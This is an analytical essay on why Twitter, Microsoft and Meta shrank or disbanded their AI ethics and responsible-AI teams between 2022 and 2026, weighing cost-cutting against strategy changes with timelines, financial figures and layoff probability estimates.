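The team's position worsened before Musk owned Twitter. Shortly before the layoffs, Chowdhury told WIRED that the pending sale had put the team's work on hold, according to Analytics Insight's *Musk Wanted Transparency in Twitter, Yet Fired the Team Behind It!*. "We were told, in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat," she said, in a remark that Tangermann's *After Saying He Wanted an Open Algorithm* also quotes. She did not say who gave the instruction, but Twitter's old management was still in charge while the sale was pending. A company waiting for a $44 billion sale to close has reason to avoid controversial research, whatever it thinks of the researchers.

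Former employees told WIRED that the team hurried to publish papers because it expected Musk to shut it down (Syme, in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*). Three weeks before the takeover, it released a study of bias in content moderation through an open-access service, so it did not have to wait for peer review. Several more papers followed. Both accounts can be true if the team paused new research while releasing finished work.

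On the evening of Thursday 3 November, Chowdhury posted a screenshot showing she had lost access to her work email. By the next day, Joan Deitchman, the team's senior engineering manager, had written that "the team is gone". Another member, Kristian Lum, said Twitter had let go of the entire team "minus one".

AdExchanger (2023) reports that Twitter cut the team from 17 members to one. The figure of 17 needs some caution, because AdExchanger also says that Microsoft cut all 30 members of its ethics and society team, when Microsoft had already moved most of them to other jobs. Lum's post and WIRED's reporting both confirm that only one person stayed after the layoffs. That person resigned later in November, so the team ceased to exist within a month of the sale.

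### Why Twitter cut this team

The debt is a good explanation for the layoffs as a whole. Twitter cut about 3,700 jobs, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk*. If each job had cost $395,000 a year, the savings would have matched Musk's $4 million a day. Managers also sought to save up to $1 billion a year on servers and cloud services, even at the risk of outages. An owner whose main aim was to remove his critics would have had no reason to cut spending on infrastructure.

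The Washington Post reported that Musk had considered cutting as many as 75% of Twitter's staff before he took over, which suggests that he already thought the company employed far too many people. But he had also known since April roughly how much interest it would owe, so he may have planned the cuts to pay for the debt. Either a shortage of money or a belief in smaller companies would have led him to cut staff.

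The debt does much less to explain why Twitter cut nearly all of the ML ethics team while keeping about half the company. If each of the 16 people cost $500,000 a year, a generous guess, dismissing them saved $8 million a year, or two days of losses at the rate Musk gave. The small saving proves little by itself, since a company that cuts 3,700 jobs has to find many of them in small groups.

Chowdhury partly blamed the new leadership's attitude. In a remark to WIRED that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published, she said people often mistake ethics work for a "woke liberal agenda" when it is scientific. Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat that she was not surprised by the layoffs, given what Twitter's leaders had indicated about ethics and trust. Both women worked in the field under threat, and neither cited an instruction from Musk to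 remove the team. Twitter did not respond when Gizmodo asked about the team's removal.

Twitter's other cuts make it more plausible that the company had a low opinion of this kind of work. It dismissed its whole human rights team (TheWrap, *Twitter’s Human Rights Lawyer Says Elon Musk Axed the Entire Human Rights*). The head of accessibility engineering, whose team made the platform easier for disabled people to use, said that he and all his engineers had lost their jobs, according to The Quint. A former employee said the diversity team had shrunk from 30 people to two (Butler, *Big Tech layoffs are hitting diversity and inclusion jobs hard*).

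A critic could have called much of these groups' work political, and none of them sold advertising or kept the site running from day to day. Either trait could explain the cuts, but Twitter's trust and safety department helps to separate the two explanations. Its staff decide which posts to remove, which is at least as political as auditing photo cropping, yet AdExchanger reports that Twitter laid off only 15% of them. Advertisers do not want their brands next to abuse, so the department protected revenue in a way that the researchers did not. Twitter probably chose which teams to cut mainly by whether it needed their work immediately, though dislike of ethics work may have made the decision easier.

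It is also possible that nobody looked closely at what the team of 17 did. Musk's managers cut half the company within about a week of the takeover, and even if they had begun their layoff lists earlier, they may have known little about such a small team.

### Musk's promise of an open algorithm

Ignorance would help explain why Musk seemed to endorse transparency and then gutted the teams in charge of it, a contradiction the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out. In March 2022, about a month before he announced his bid, Musk wrote that Twitter's algorithm "needs to be open source". Deitchman described her team as the one "pushing for algorithmic transparency and algorithmic choice".

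By April 2023 Musk was saying that he had opened the recommendation algorithm to outside scrutiny, so he did pursue some form of transparency without the team. He and the researchers probably meant different things by transparency. Musk wanted to publish the code, while the researchers wanted to measure how the system affected people. Code alone does not reveal those effects, because Twitter's timeline came from many models working together and the effects depended on how users behaved. Someone who believed that publishing the code was enough would have seen little need for the people who ran the audits.

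His wish for openness is therefore no reason to doubt that he placed a low value on the team, but it does suggest that he didn't want to stop all outside scrutiny of the algorithm.

Twitter took on the debt and the new owner on the same day, so the timing does not reveal which one led to the team's cuts. Under the old owners and without the new debt, the team would probably have survived the winter, because Twitter had years of cash and its management had publicized the team's findings even when they were embarrassing. If Musk had bought the company without borrowing, the team's chances would have been much poorer, because he thought Twitter had too many staff and showed no sign of valuing the team's work. The old management might also have made deep cuts if it had faced the same interest bill, but it is less likely to have kept only one member of a team it had spent the previous year promoting.

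## Dating the decision and comparing it with wider layoffs: Microsoft, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank in stages, so the order of events is a much better guide to the causes than it was at Twitter. Microsoft moved most of the team to other jobs in October 2022, three months before it announced 10,000 layoffs. News of the team's end came out in March 2023, while those layoffs were under way, so they looked like the obvious cause.

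### Working back from the news

The end of a team has at least three dates: when leaders decided on it, when they told the staff, and when outsiders found out. The date of the decision matters most, because nothing that happened later can have caused the decision. Companies rarely publish that date, but one can usually narrow it down by finding the last sign that leaders expected the team to continue and the first sign that they did not.

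Journalists disagree about when Microsoft told the staff. Platformer, which broke the story, gives 6 March 2023. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, counts the team among the 10,000 people Microsoft dismissed in January. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report, gives mid-March, which is roughly when the news broke. Platformer's date is the most credible because the outlet also gives the hour of the video call and was careful enough to correct its account of which software Microsoft used for it.

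Employees' online job profiles could mislead in the other direction. Nadella (2023), the chief executive, promised eligible US staff 60 days' notice in his memo announcing the layoffs, *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*. An eligible employee told on 6 March would have stayed on the payroll until about 5 May.

| Date | Event | Size of the team |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The team reaches its peak | About 30 |
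| About May 2022 | Ethicists and other staff warn in writing about a planned chatbot | Not reported |
| Summer 2022 | Nadella decides OpenAI's technology is ready and pushes every product team to adopt AI | Not reported |
| October 2022 | Microsoft moves most of the team to other groups | About 7 afterwards |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | About 7 |
| December 2022 | An executive tells the remaining members that their work is still vital | About 7 |
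| 18 January 2023 | Nadella announces 10,000 layoffs | About 7 |
| February 2023 | Microsoft launches its Bing chatbot | About 7 |
| 6 March 2023 | Microsoft tells the remaining members that it is closing the team | None |

Nobody has reported how large the team was just before October 2022. If most of its members moved and about seven stayed, it must have had roughly 15 or more people, and no more than its peak of about 30. If it had already shrunk to 15, it was in decline before the company rushed to use OpenAI's models, and that rush would explain only part of the loss.

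The October decision was probably made between the summer and early autumn of 2022. That rules out ChatGPT's success and the layoff announcement, two popular explanations, because both came later. Microsoft was already cutting jobs, though. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft announces plan to lay off 10,000 employees, 5% of workforce* (2023) mentions two smaller rounds of layoffs, in July and October 2022. Leaders may have been planning the January cuts for some time. But as at Google, the transfers saved no salaries, so cost-cutting is a poor explanation for them.

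Microsoft seems to have decided between the December message and 6 March to close what was left of the team. This window is less certain because the executive who wrote the message may not have known his superiors' plans, or may have wanted to keep people working.

### The recorded meeting

That executive was John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI. He met with the team after the October reorganization, and Platformer obtained a recording. Montgomery said there was "very very high" pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's latest models and their successors to customers fast. He said much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the organization.

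One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. The employee accepted that there were business issues, but said the team had always worried about Microsoft's effect on society and that the harm so far had been significant. Montgomery refused because the pressure had not changed, and added that the staff did not have the view of events that he had. When others asked about the team's future, he said it was not going away but "evolving", with the central hub passing its abilities and responsibilities to the product teams.

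This is unusually good evidence of a motive because Montgomery was speaking privately, at the time, to people who could see for themselves what was happening in the company. Other evidence supports his account, which matters because a manager may find it convenient to blame his superiors. The New York Times, drawing on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google, also reported Nadella's push that summer. Microsoft itself later linked the transfers to new investment in OpenAI's technology.

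The recording explains the October transfers but cannot by itself explain the closure in March. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, conflates the two and attributes the team's final elimination largely to pressure from Nadella and Scott. Yet in the recorded meeting, Montgomery told staff that the team would survive. Bove's summary of the recording adds that executives did not appreciate calls to slow down, but the excerpts Platformer published contain no such remark. Montgomery spoke about speed and did not criticize the team's work.

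### The team's warnings

The team had given its leaders reasons to be annoyed. Its memo about imitations of artists concerned Bing Image Creator, which Microsoft launched in a few countries that October. The researchers also objected to OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of such images. They proposed blocking artists' names and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the artist's name.

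Employees say Microsoft adopted neither idea, while Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch. Both can be true if it made other changes, but Microsoft did not say what it changed. Microsoft also said the memo had prompted further work by its responsible-AI staff.

The memo warned largely of commercial risks, such as complaints from artists, bad publicity and damage to Microsoft's brand, which fits the team's claim that it generally tried to support product development. The legal worry was also reasonable, since in February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI for allegedly using more than 12 million of its images without permission to build an image generator.

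The team also gave warnings before Microsoft closed it in March, about a month after the Bing chatbot launched. Its remaining members had joined daily meetings with the Bing team, and after the launch they recorded their concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its errors or mistake it for a human.

There is no direct evidence of retaliation, although that sequence would fit it. Leaders who wanted to silence the last seven members would hardly have sent them to daily meetings about the company's most important new product. The known quarrel in October was about the transfers, so the decision caused it.

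A milder version is more plausible. According to Communications Today, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email in March 2023 that worrying about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". Nobody has connected him with the decision to close the team. But if his view was common among executives that spring, a team whose job was to look for problems early would have had few defenders.

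### Could evenly spread layoffs have taken all seven?

Microsoft had 221,000 employees in June 2022, according to Fortune (2023), so 10,000 layoffs took about 4.5% of them. Suppose that every employee had the same 4.5% chance of losing their job, whoever else lost theirs. On average, a team of seven would then lose about 0.3 of a person, and nearly three times out of four it would lose nobody. The chance of losing all seven is 0.045 multiplied by itself seven times:

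0.045⁷ ≈ 0.00000000037, or about 4 in 10 billion.

Twitter cut about half its staff, and its ML ethics team went from 17 people to one. If each of the 17 had independently faced a 50% chance of being cut, there would be 2¹⁷, or 131,072, equally likely outcomes. Everyone is cut in one of them, and exactly one person stays in 17, so the chance of losing at least 16 people would be 18 in 131,072, or about 1 in 7,300.

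| | Microsoft | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all staff laid off | About 4.5% | About 50% |
| What happened to the team | All 7 went | 16 of 17 went |
| Chance if each person's risk was equal and independent | About 4 in 10 billion | About 1 in 7,300 |
| Chance if the company cut only whole teams, at random | About 1 in 22 | About 1 in 2 |

These odds need correcting because people run the test only on teams that have already disappeared. If all of Microsoft's staff had worked in teams of seven, there would have been about 31,600 teams, and the chance of at least one losing everybody would still be only about 1 in 85,000. Twitter's staff would have formed about 435 teams of 17, and the chance of at least one losing 16 or more people is about 6%. Evenly spread cuts therefore can't plausibly explain what happened at Microsoft, but the evidence against them at Twitter is much weaker than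 the uncorrected odds suggest.

The result also depends on when one starts counting. If the Microsoft team still had 30 people before the October transfers, seven of those 30 eventually lost their jobs. At a layoff rate of 4.5%, the chance of losing seven or more out of 30 is about 1 in 3,300, which is still small but about 800,000 times larger than the chance of losing everyone on a team of seven.

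More importantly, layoffs are not independent, because managers close projects and lay off everyone on them together. Mackie notes that Microsoft eliminated entire teams in this round, including those behind AltspaceVR, a virtual-reality social platform, and the Mixed Reality Toolkit. If Microsoft had made all its cuts this way and chosen the teams at random, any given team would have had about a 1 in 22 chance of being eliminated, so losing a particular team would not have been remarkable.

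The tiny probability therefore rules out only cuts spread evenly over individuals, which few companies make. Somebody chose to close the team as a unit, but we can't tell why from the calculation, which would give the same result whether the manager thought the team useless, expensive, redundant or troublesome.

### Twenty-five minutes of profit

Microsoft was not under financial stress when it closed the team. In that quarter it made a net profit of $18.3 billion, up 9% on a year earlier, according to its *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2023). Its operations brought in $24.4 billion in cash and it spent $6.6 billion on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of $17.8 billion. It held $104.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than twice its debt, and returned $9.7 billion to shareholders.

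In the same filing, Microsoft reported spending $14.4 billion that quarter on research, sales and administration, or about $260,000 a year for each of its 221,000 employees. This is only a rough guide to what an employee cost, because it includes expenses other than pay and leaves out pay counted as a cost of producing goods and services. AI specialists probably cost more than average, so $500,000 each is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, seven would cost $3.5 million a year, or about 25 minutes of Microsoft's profit. The team at its peak size of 30 would have cost less than two hours' profit.

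The $11 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI would have paid for those seven people for about 3,100 years. The comparison is a little unfair because a stake in OpenAI, unlike salaries, is an asset that might grow in value, but it does show that Microsoft had money available for AI. Engadget observed in January that Microsoft might still invest another $10 billion in OpenAI despite its cost-cutting.

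Cost discipline is a better explanation for the layoffs as a whole. Microsoft (2023) reported that profit fell 12% to $16.4 billion in the last quarter of 2022, partly because of a $1.2 billion charge for severance, hardware changes and office leases. The company attributed the job cuts to "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer priorities", according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Still, Microsoft could have afforded to keep all 10,000 jobs, which at $260,000 each cost $2.6 billion a year, or about 13 days of profit.

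Overhiring, a common explanation for Microsoft's layoffs, does not fit the ethics and society team. Joshua White, a finance professor at Vanderbilt University, told Fortune that the company had hired too exuberantly, and its workforce did grow by about 36% in the two years to June 2022. But the team was largest in 2020, so it had no recent surplus to cut.

Nadella's memo also gave a strategic reason. He wrote that Microsoft would move money and people into areas of long-term growth, keep hiring there, and withdraw from others. He called AI the next major wave of computing. An AI team might have expected protection under this policy, but this one got none, which suggests that Microsoft's leaders did not consider its work part of that priority.

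### Microsoft's explanation

Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office of Responsible AI, gave Microsoft's fullest account in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), about eight weeks after the closure. In 2022, she wrote, Microsoft had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and had moved ethics and society staff into user research and design teams. It then made the "hard decision" to wind down the rest of the team, which affected seven people. She said Microsoft's work on privacy, security and accessibility had taught it that one specialist team could not do the job, and that each business group had to take responsibility.

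Her office remained, as did teams that advised senior leaders and helped engineers use responsible-AI tools in the cloud, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, and said the number had grown since 2017. The seven were equal to about 5% of the full-time staff. The comparison with 2017 is generous to Microsoft, though, because the ethics and society team peaked in 2020. Crampton gave no company-wide figure for that year or for 2022, so her numbers do not show whether total staffing rose or fell while the team was shrinking.

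Her argument justifies the October transfers well. It is less convincing for March, because if ethics specialists were more useful inside product teams, Microsoft could have moved the last seven there too. The general layoffs explain why it dismissed them instead. Managers had to cut 10,000 jobs, and by then this team was easy to cut, since its remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans and the company had already decided that the work belonged elsewhere.

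Microsoft most likely shrank the team in a strategic reorganization in October 2022, then eliminated the rest in a layoff to cut costs. The evidence for the strategic reorganization is strong, because a recording, several anonymous employees and the company itself broadly agree. There is less evidence that the layoff was meant to cut costs, because nobody has published the reason Montgomery gave on 6 March. The seven remaining members might have carried on for a while without the wider layoffs, as the December message implied. If Microsoft had not rushed to use OpenAI's models, the team would still have had 15 to 30 people when the layoffs came, and the company would have had less reason to think it redundant.

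### Staffing since the closure

Microsoft's responsible-AI workforce grew from 350 people to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, according to the company's first transparency report, published in May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) adds that more than half worked on the subject full time. That implies over 200 full-time staff, up from 129 in May 2023, so full-time staffing grew much faster than the total. Some of the increase came from existing employees who took on the work, and the number of new hires is unclear.

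In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy guessed that the 400 people Microsoft counted as working on responsible AI, many of them part-time, amounted to about 300 full-time posts. It compared these with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023 and concluded that no more than about 4% worked on responsible AI. The percentage is only a rough guide, because Microsoft's 400 includes people in sales and policy, whom the outside estimate may not have counted as AI employees.

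The figure of just over 400, for the end of 2023, seems to be the latest public headcount. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a network of vice-presidents, division leads and "champions" across the company and gives attendance figures for their training, but no headcount. The chapter on people in the 2026 report also has no total. Microsoft says there that it has put more into the staff who build custom AI systems for customers, but not how many there are.

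The workload has grown. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 requests for review of sensitive uses since 2019. Over 450 of them came in the year to June 2026, compared with an average of roughly 240 a year before that. If the number of reviewers has not risen too, each case now gets about half as much of their time, unless better tools have made up the difference.

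## Separating cost-cutting from a change of strategy: Meta since 2022

Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg ran throughout this period, disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, in a quarter when net profit fell by half. It broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, just after reporting that quarterly profit had more than doubled. The second breakup suggests that falling profits are not the only threat to such teams.

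### Two teams, three reorganizations

At the start of 2022, Meta's Responsible AI team, which worked to reduce bias in the company's models, belonged to a central AI division under Jerome Pesenti. On 2 June, Meta (2022) announced that it was splitting up the division and that Pesenti was leaving. It said that a central organization had struggled to integrate its work into products, so product groups would now own the AI systems they used. The teams behind recommendations and advertising went to product engineering, and the augmented-reality group went to Reality Labs, which makes headsets.

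Meta moved Responsible AI to Social Impact, which developed tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. That does not fit Meta's reason very well, because joining a group that serves charities does not bring a team that checks models for bias any closer to those models. Still, the whole division was moving, Pesenti had worked on the plan for months, and Meta had not yet reported the fall in revenue that preceded its cost-cutting. The June move was probably a strategic reorganization in which Responsible AI was a minor concern.

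Responsible Innovation was a separate team of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists. Margaret Stewart, a Meta vice president, set it up in 2018 to help product teams find potential harms to society early. When Meta disbanded it, a representative said most members would move to other roles but not all were guaranteed new jobs (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Meta also said it remained committed to the team's objectives. Six months later, it told Bove that most of the members were still at the company and working directly with product teams.

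Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, or 13% of its workforce, as VentureBeat reported, and Zuckerberg announced another 10,000 cuts the following March. In November 2023 the company broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members went to the generative AI team, which Meta had formed that February to build products, and the others went to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict.

### Meta's finances at each step

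The table's figures are in billions of dollars per quarter and come from Meta's third-quarter results (Meta, 2022; Meta, 2023). The half-year figures are quarterly averages, calculated by subtracting the third quarter from the nine-month total and dividing by two. The November events appear beside the quarter that ended in September because those were the latest results Meta had published by then.

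| Event | Results used | Revenue | Operating profit | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022: Responsible AI joins Social Impact | First half of 2022 | 28.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| September 2022: Meta disbands Responsible Innovation, with its shares down more than 50% since January | Third quarter of 2022 | 27.7 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| November 2022: 11,000 layoffs | Third quarter of 2022 | 27.7 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
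| Spring 2023: further layoffs | First half of 2023 | 30.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| November 2023: Meta breaks up Responsible AI | Third quarter of 2023 | 34.1 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 13.6 |

Meta's free cash flow fell from $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2021 to $0.2 billion in the third quarter of 2022. Over the same period, its quarterly capital spending rose from $4.5 billion to $9.5 billion. If capital spending had stayed at the earlier level, free cash flow would have been about $5.1 billion. Meta also held $41.8 billion in cash and securities against $9.9 billion of long-term debt. It bought back $6.6 billion of its own shares that quarter, which a company struggling to pay its bills would be unlikely to do.

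This rules out financial stress, but not cost discipline. In July 2022 Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since it went public a decade earlier, and Zuckerberg responded that teams were "going to shrink". Taylor also mentions investors' doubts about the $10 billion Meta was putting into the metaverse, its virtual-reality project.

On 26 October 2022, Meta told investors that it expected to have about as many employees at the end of 2023 as it had then, roughly 87,000. Within weeks it laid off 11,000 people. The business can't have changed that much in those weeks, so pressure from investors is a likely reason, although Meta may have been preparing the layoffs when it made the forecast.

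A year later, that pressure had eased. Meta's revenue was up 23%, its costs were down 7%, and its headcount was down 24%, to 66,185. In October 2023 it reported that it had "substantially completed" the planned layoffs. The break-up of Responsible AI therefore came after the main round of cost-cutting.

### Where the people and the money went

To separate cost-cutting from a change of strategy, one can first check whether the team's members kept their jobs. If they did, the hiring plans or budget of the division that received them can show whether it was growing. It also helps to know whether the company refilled any empty posts and what it did with the savings.

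Moving staff to a growing division suggests a change of strategy, while removing posts suggests cost-cutting. But a company can remove posts while spending more overall, so job cuts are best considered alongside total spending.

| | Spending on a new priority is rising | Total spending is flat or falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff move** | Strategic reorganization | Consolidation; the company may leave posts empty as people resign |
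| **Posts disappear** | A change of strategy through layoffs | Cost-cutting |

The Responsible AI break-up of November 2023 fits a strategic reorganization. The generative AI group was nine months old and reported directly to the chief product officer, and Meta was on the defensive against rivals, according to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*. In October Meta forecast that capital spending would rise from $27–29 billion in 2023 to $30–35 billion in 2024, and that it would hire in priority areas. BitcoinMiningStock's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2023 Earnings Call* summarizes the company's plan to make AI its top investment priority and staff it mainly by moving existing employees. Meta moved the Responsible AI staff the next month, consistent with that plan.

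Responsible Innovation is harder to classify. Most of its members stayed at Meta, as they would in a reorganization, but the company did not guarantee all of them new jobs. Leaders who break up a team to serve a new priority usually know where they want its people, and there is no sign that Meta needed these people for another project. Cost-cutting is more likely to have been the main cause, combined with the low opinion of the team that Zvika Krieger, its former head, described.

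Meta's total spending does little to separate cost-cutting from a change of strategy in this case, because it was still rising. Costs in that quarter were 19% higher than a year earlier, and in October 2022 Meta forecast total expenses of $96–101 billion for 2023, up from $85–87 billion in 2022. It was restricting some teams while spending more on data centres and headsets, and it attributed nearly all of the planned growth in capital spending to AI. The savings showed later, and by October 2023 Meta had lowered its forecast for that year's expenses to $87–89 billion.

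### What remained of Responsible AI

Meta's Responsible AI team had already shrunk by the time the company broke it up. It had 30 members in 2020, grew to nearly 40, and was down to about 25 by autumn 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*. That article relays Business Insider's reporting and was partly AI-written, so the figures are best treated as approximate. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* mentions that Meta had laid off some of the team earlier in 2023.

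The team shrank from 40 people to 25, a loss of about 38%, while Meta's whole workforce shrank by 24% in the year to September 2023. At the company's rate, the team would have kept about 30 people. A few resignations could explain the difference of five, and it is unclear when the team was at its largest. So there is much less reason than at Twitter or Microsoft to think that managers singled out the team in the layoffs.

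The team also seems to have had little autonomy. After it joined Social Impact, it focused more on compliance, which one insider described as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti said that Esteban Arcaute, the team's technical engineering lead, had begun this shift in 2022. He considered it reasonable but acknowledged not everyone liked it.

The team published more than 20 "system cards", which explain how Facebook's and Instagram's recommendation systems work. Some insiders thought the cards took too long to produce, and the team faced conflicting interests and competition for resources. One would expect such problems in a team that depended on others' cooperation, and there is no sign that it could hold back a launch.

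In March 2023 Arcaute, by then the director of Responsible AI, told Bove that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta". The company said it had already integrated these staff more closely with product design groups, so the November break-up completed a process that had begun in June 2022. At the time of the break-up, Meta said the members would keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company. These assurances don't help identify the cause, because a company would give them whether it was saving money or changing strategy.

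The team's decline therefore probably had two causes. Cost-cutting explains the loss of at least some of the roughly 15 people who had already gone, and a strategic reorganization dispersed the remaining 25. News reports in November 2023 concentrated on the reorganization.

### When a strategy is meant for investors

The test works less well when a company changes its strategy to please its shareholders. In early 2023, on a call with investors, Zuckerberg indicated that AI would be central to Meta's new efficiency push, according to Bove. Meta also gives both motives for the restructuring, saying the measures were meant "to pursue greater efficiency and to realign our business and strategic priorities".

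Investors who want lower costs one year may want faster progress in AI the next. Zuckerberg would have moved the Responsible AI staff to the same teams whether he mainly wanted to reassure shareholders or thought generative AI was essential to Meta's products. In the first case, the move would still be a strategic reorganization, but investors would be part of its cause.

One way to tell the difference is to see whether leaders stick to a strategy that investors dislike. Despite doubts about the metaverse, Meta forecast in October 2022 that Reality Labs' losses would grow significantly the next year. The division lost $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2022 and about the same in the third quarter of 2023. Zuckerberg was evidently willing to disappoint shareholders for a project he believed in, which makes it more plausible that he believed in generative AI too. But he may also have wanted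 to please shareholders, since their preferences and his may have coincided in this case.

As at Microsoft, the test can also mislead if applied too early. Meta's March 2023 statement about Responsible Innovation's members is better evidence than its promise the previous September because it came after the November layoffs. However, Meta gave no number for "most".

### Automated risk reviews in 2025

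Meta's later cuts affected its risk reviewers, who assessed whether new features might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread false or toxic content. Their work overlapped with responsible AI because they also reviewed changes to Meta's algorithms, though they were not strictly a responsible-AI team.

Under the old system, a product team could not release an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, for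 instance if the risks were new or the product team wanted more feedback.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams" and wanted to simplify decisions. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The plan appears to have been broader, since according to the internal documents Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Meta also said that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

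Krieger objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic. She argued that a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI, with people checking the system.

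In October 2025, about seven months after his post, Protti announced job cuts. Meta let go of more than 100 people, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing a New York Times report. Protti wrote that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable. He added, "We don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did" (quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*).

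Meta began automating the reviews in the spring and cut the reviewers in the autumn. That order is consistent with his explanation, but also with Meta having automated the reviews in order to cut staff. Radical Compliance suggests that Meta may have just improved its processes after years of erratic hiring, and notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI. It also warns that chief executives may use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted.

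Meta was not short of money. Its revenue was $89.8 billion in the first half of 2025, compared with $164.5 billion in all of 2024, and it had promised to invest $72 billion in AI that year. If each of 100 reviewers cost $500,000 a year, the cuts would have saved $50 million a year, less than a thousandth of that investment.

In the same week, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Fortune, 2025). Meta was cutting jobs while spending more on AI, and its leaders gave speed or simpler decisions as a reason for both the automated reviews and the smaller AI unit. A change of strategy therefore explains the layoffs better than cost-cutting alone.

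Meta also could not have abandoned privacy reviews completely. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case, and the settlement requires privacy controls and independent audits every two years until 2039. According to Radical Compliance, the reviewers seem to have belonged to the teams responsible for complying with the settlement. In the European Union, where online platforms face stricter rules, Meta planned to leave decisions about products and user data with its Irish headquarters. The differences between regions suggest that the law, as well as the quality of the software, affected how much human oversight Meta kept.

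### Layoffs and safety hires in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). It also planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion that year, much of it on AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even if each lost job had cost $500,000 a year, the layoffs would have saved $4 billion a year, which would cover only 5 to 8% of the planned increase over the $72 billion promised for 2025.

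Meta also hoped that AI would do more of its employees' work. Under an internal plan called Project OT, it considered cutting some teams by up to 60%. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta then cancelled a second wave of layoffs because its AI agents had not performed as well as it hoped. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which draws on internal documents, adds that employees rebelled. This failure is a reason to want independent evidence when Meta says that software has made employees unnecessary. It does not prove that the automated risk reviews work badly, since an AI system may handle a questionnaire better than a whole team's duties.

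Content moderation teams, which deal with harmful posts, may have lost a larger share of their staff than most teams at Meta. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for this work. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. If accurate, those cuts were several times the company average of 10%. This would fit with Meta cutting jobs where it thought AI could replace people, but the estimate comes from one employee and covers only some teams.

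Neither cost-cutting nor a change of strategy explains well why a group of AI safety staff left Meta in autumn 2026. In June, Meta had hired three founders of Virtue AI, an AI security start-up, to stress-test and improve its AI safety protocols, according to *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Four months later it was letting go of the employees it had hired from the company, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). Meta spokesperson Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI unit, remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

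A disagreement with colleagues or managers is a more plausible reason for these departures than cost-cutting or a change of strategy. Under the test, they would count as a change of strategy through layoffs, because the staff left while Meta was spending heavily on AI. But Meta had recruited them only four months earlier, for work it says it still considers important, and it has announced no new priority that would make their skills unnecessary. Saving a few salaries would have made almost no difference to its budget. Stone described something close to a disagreement, though "work styles" could mean anything from office habits to how strictly to test a model before release.

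## Looking for internal conflict: OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024

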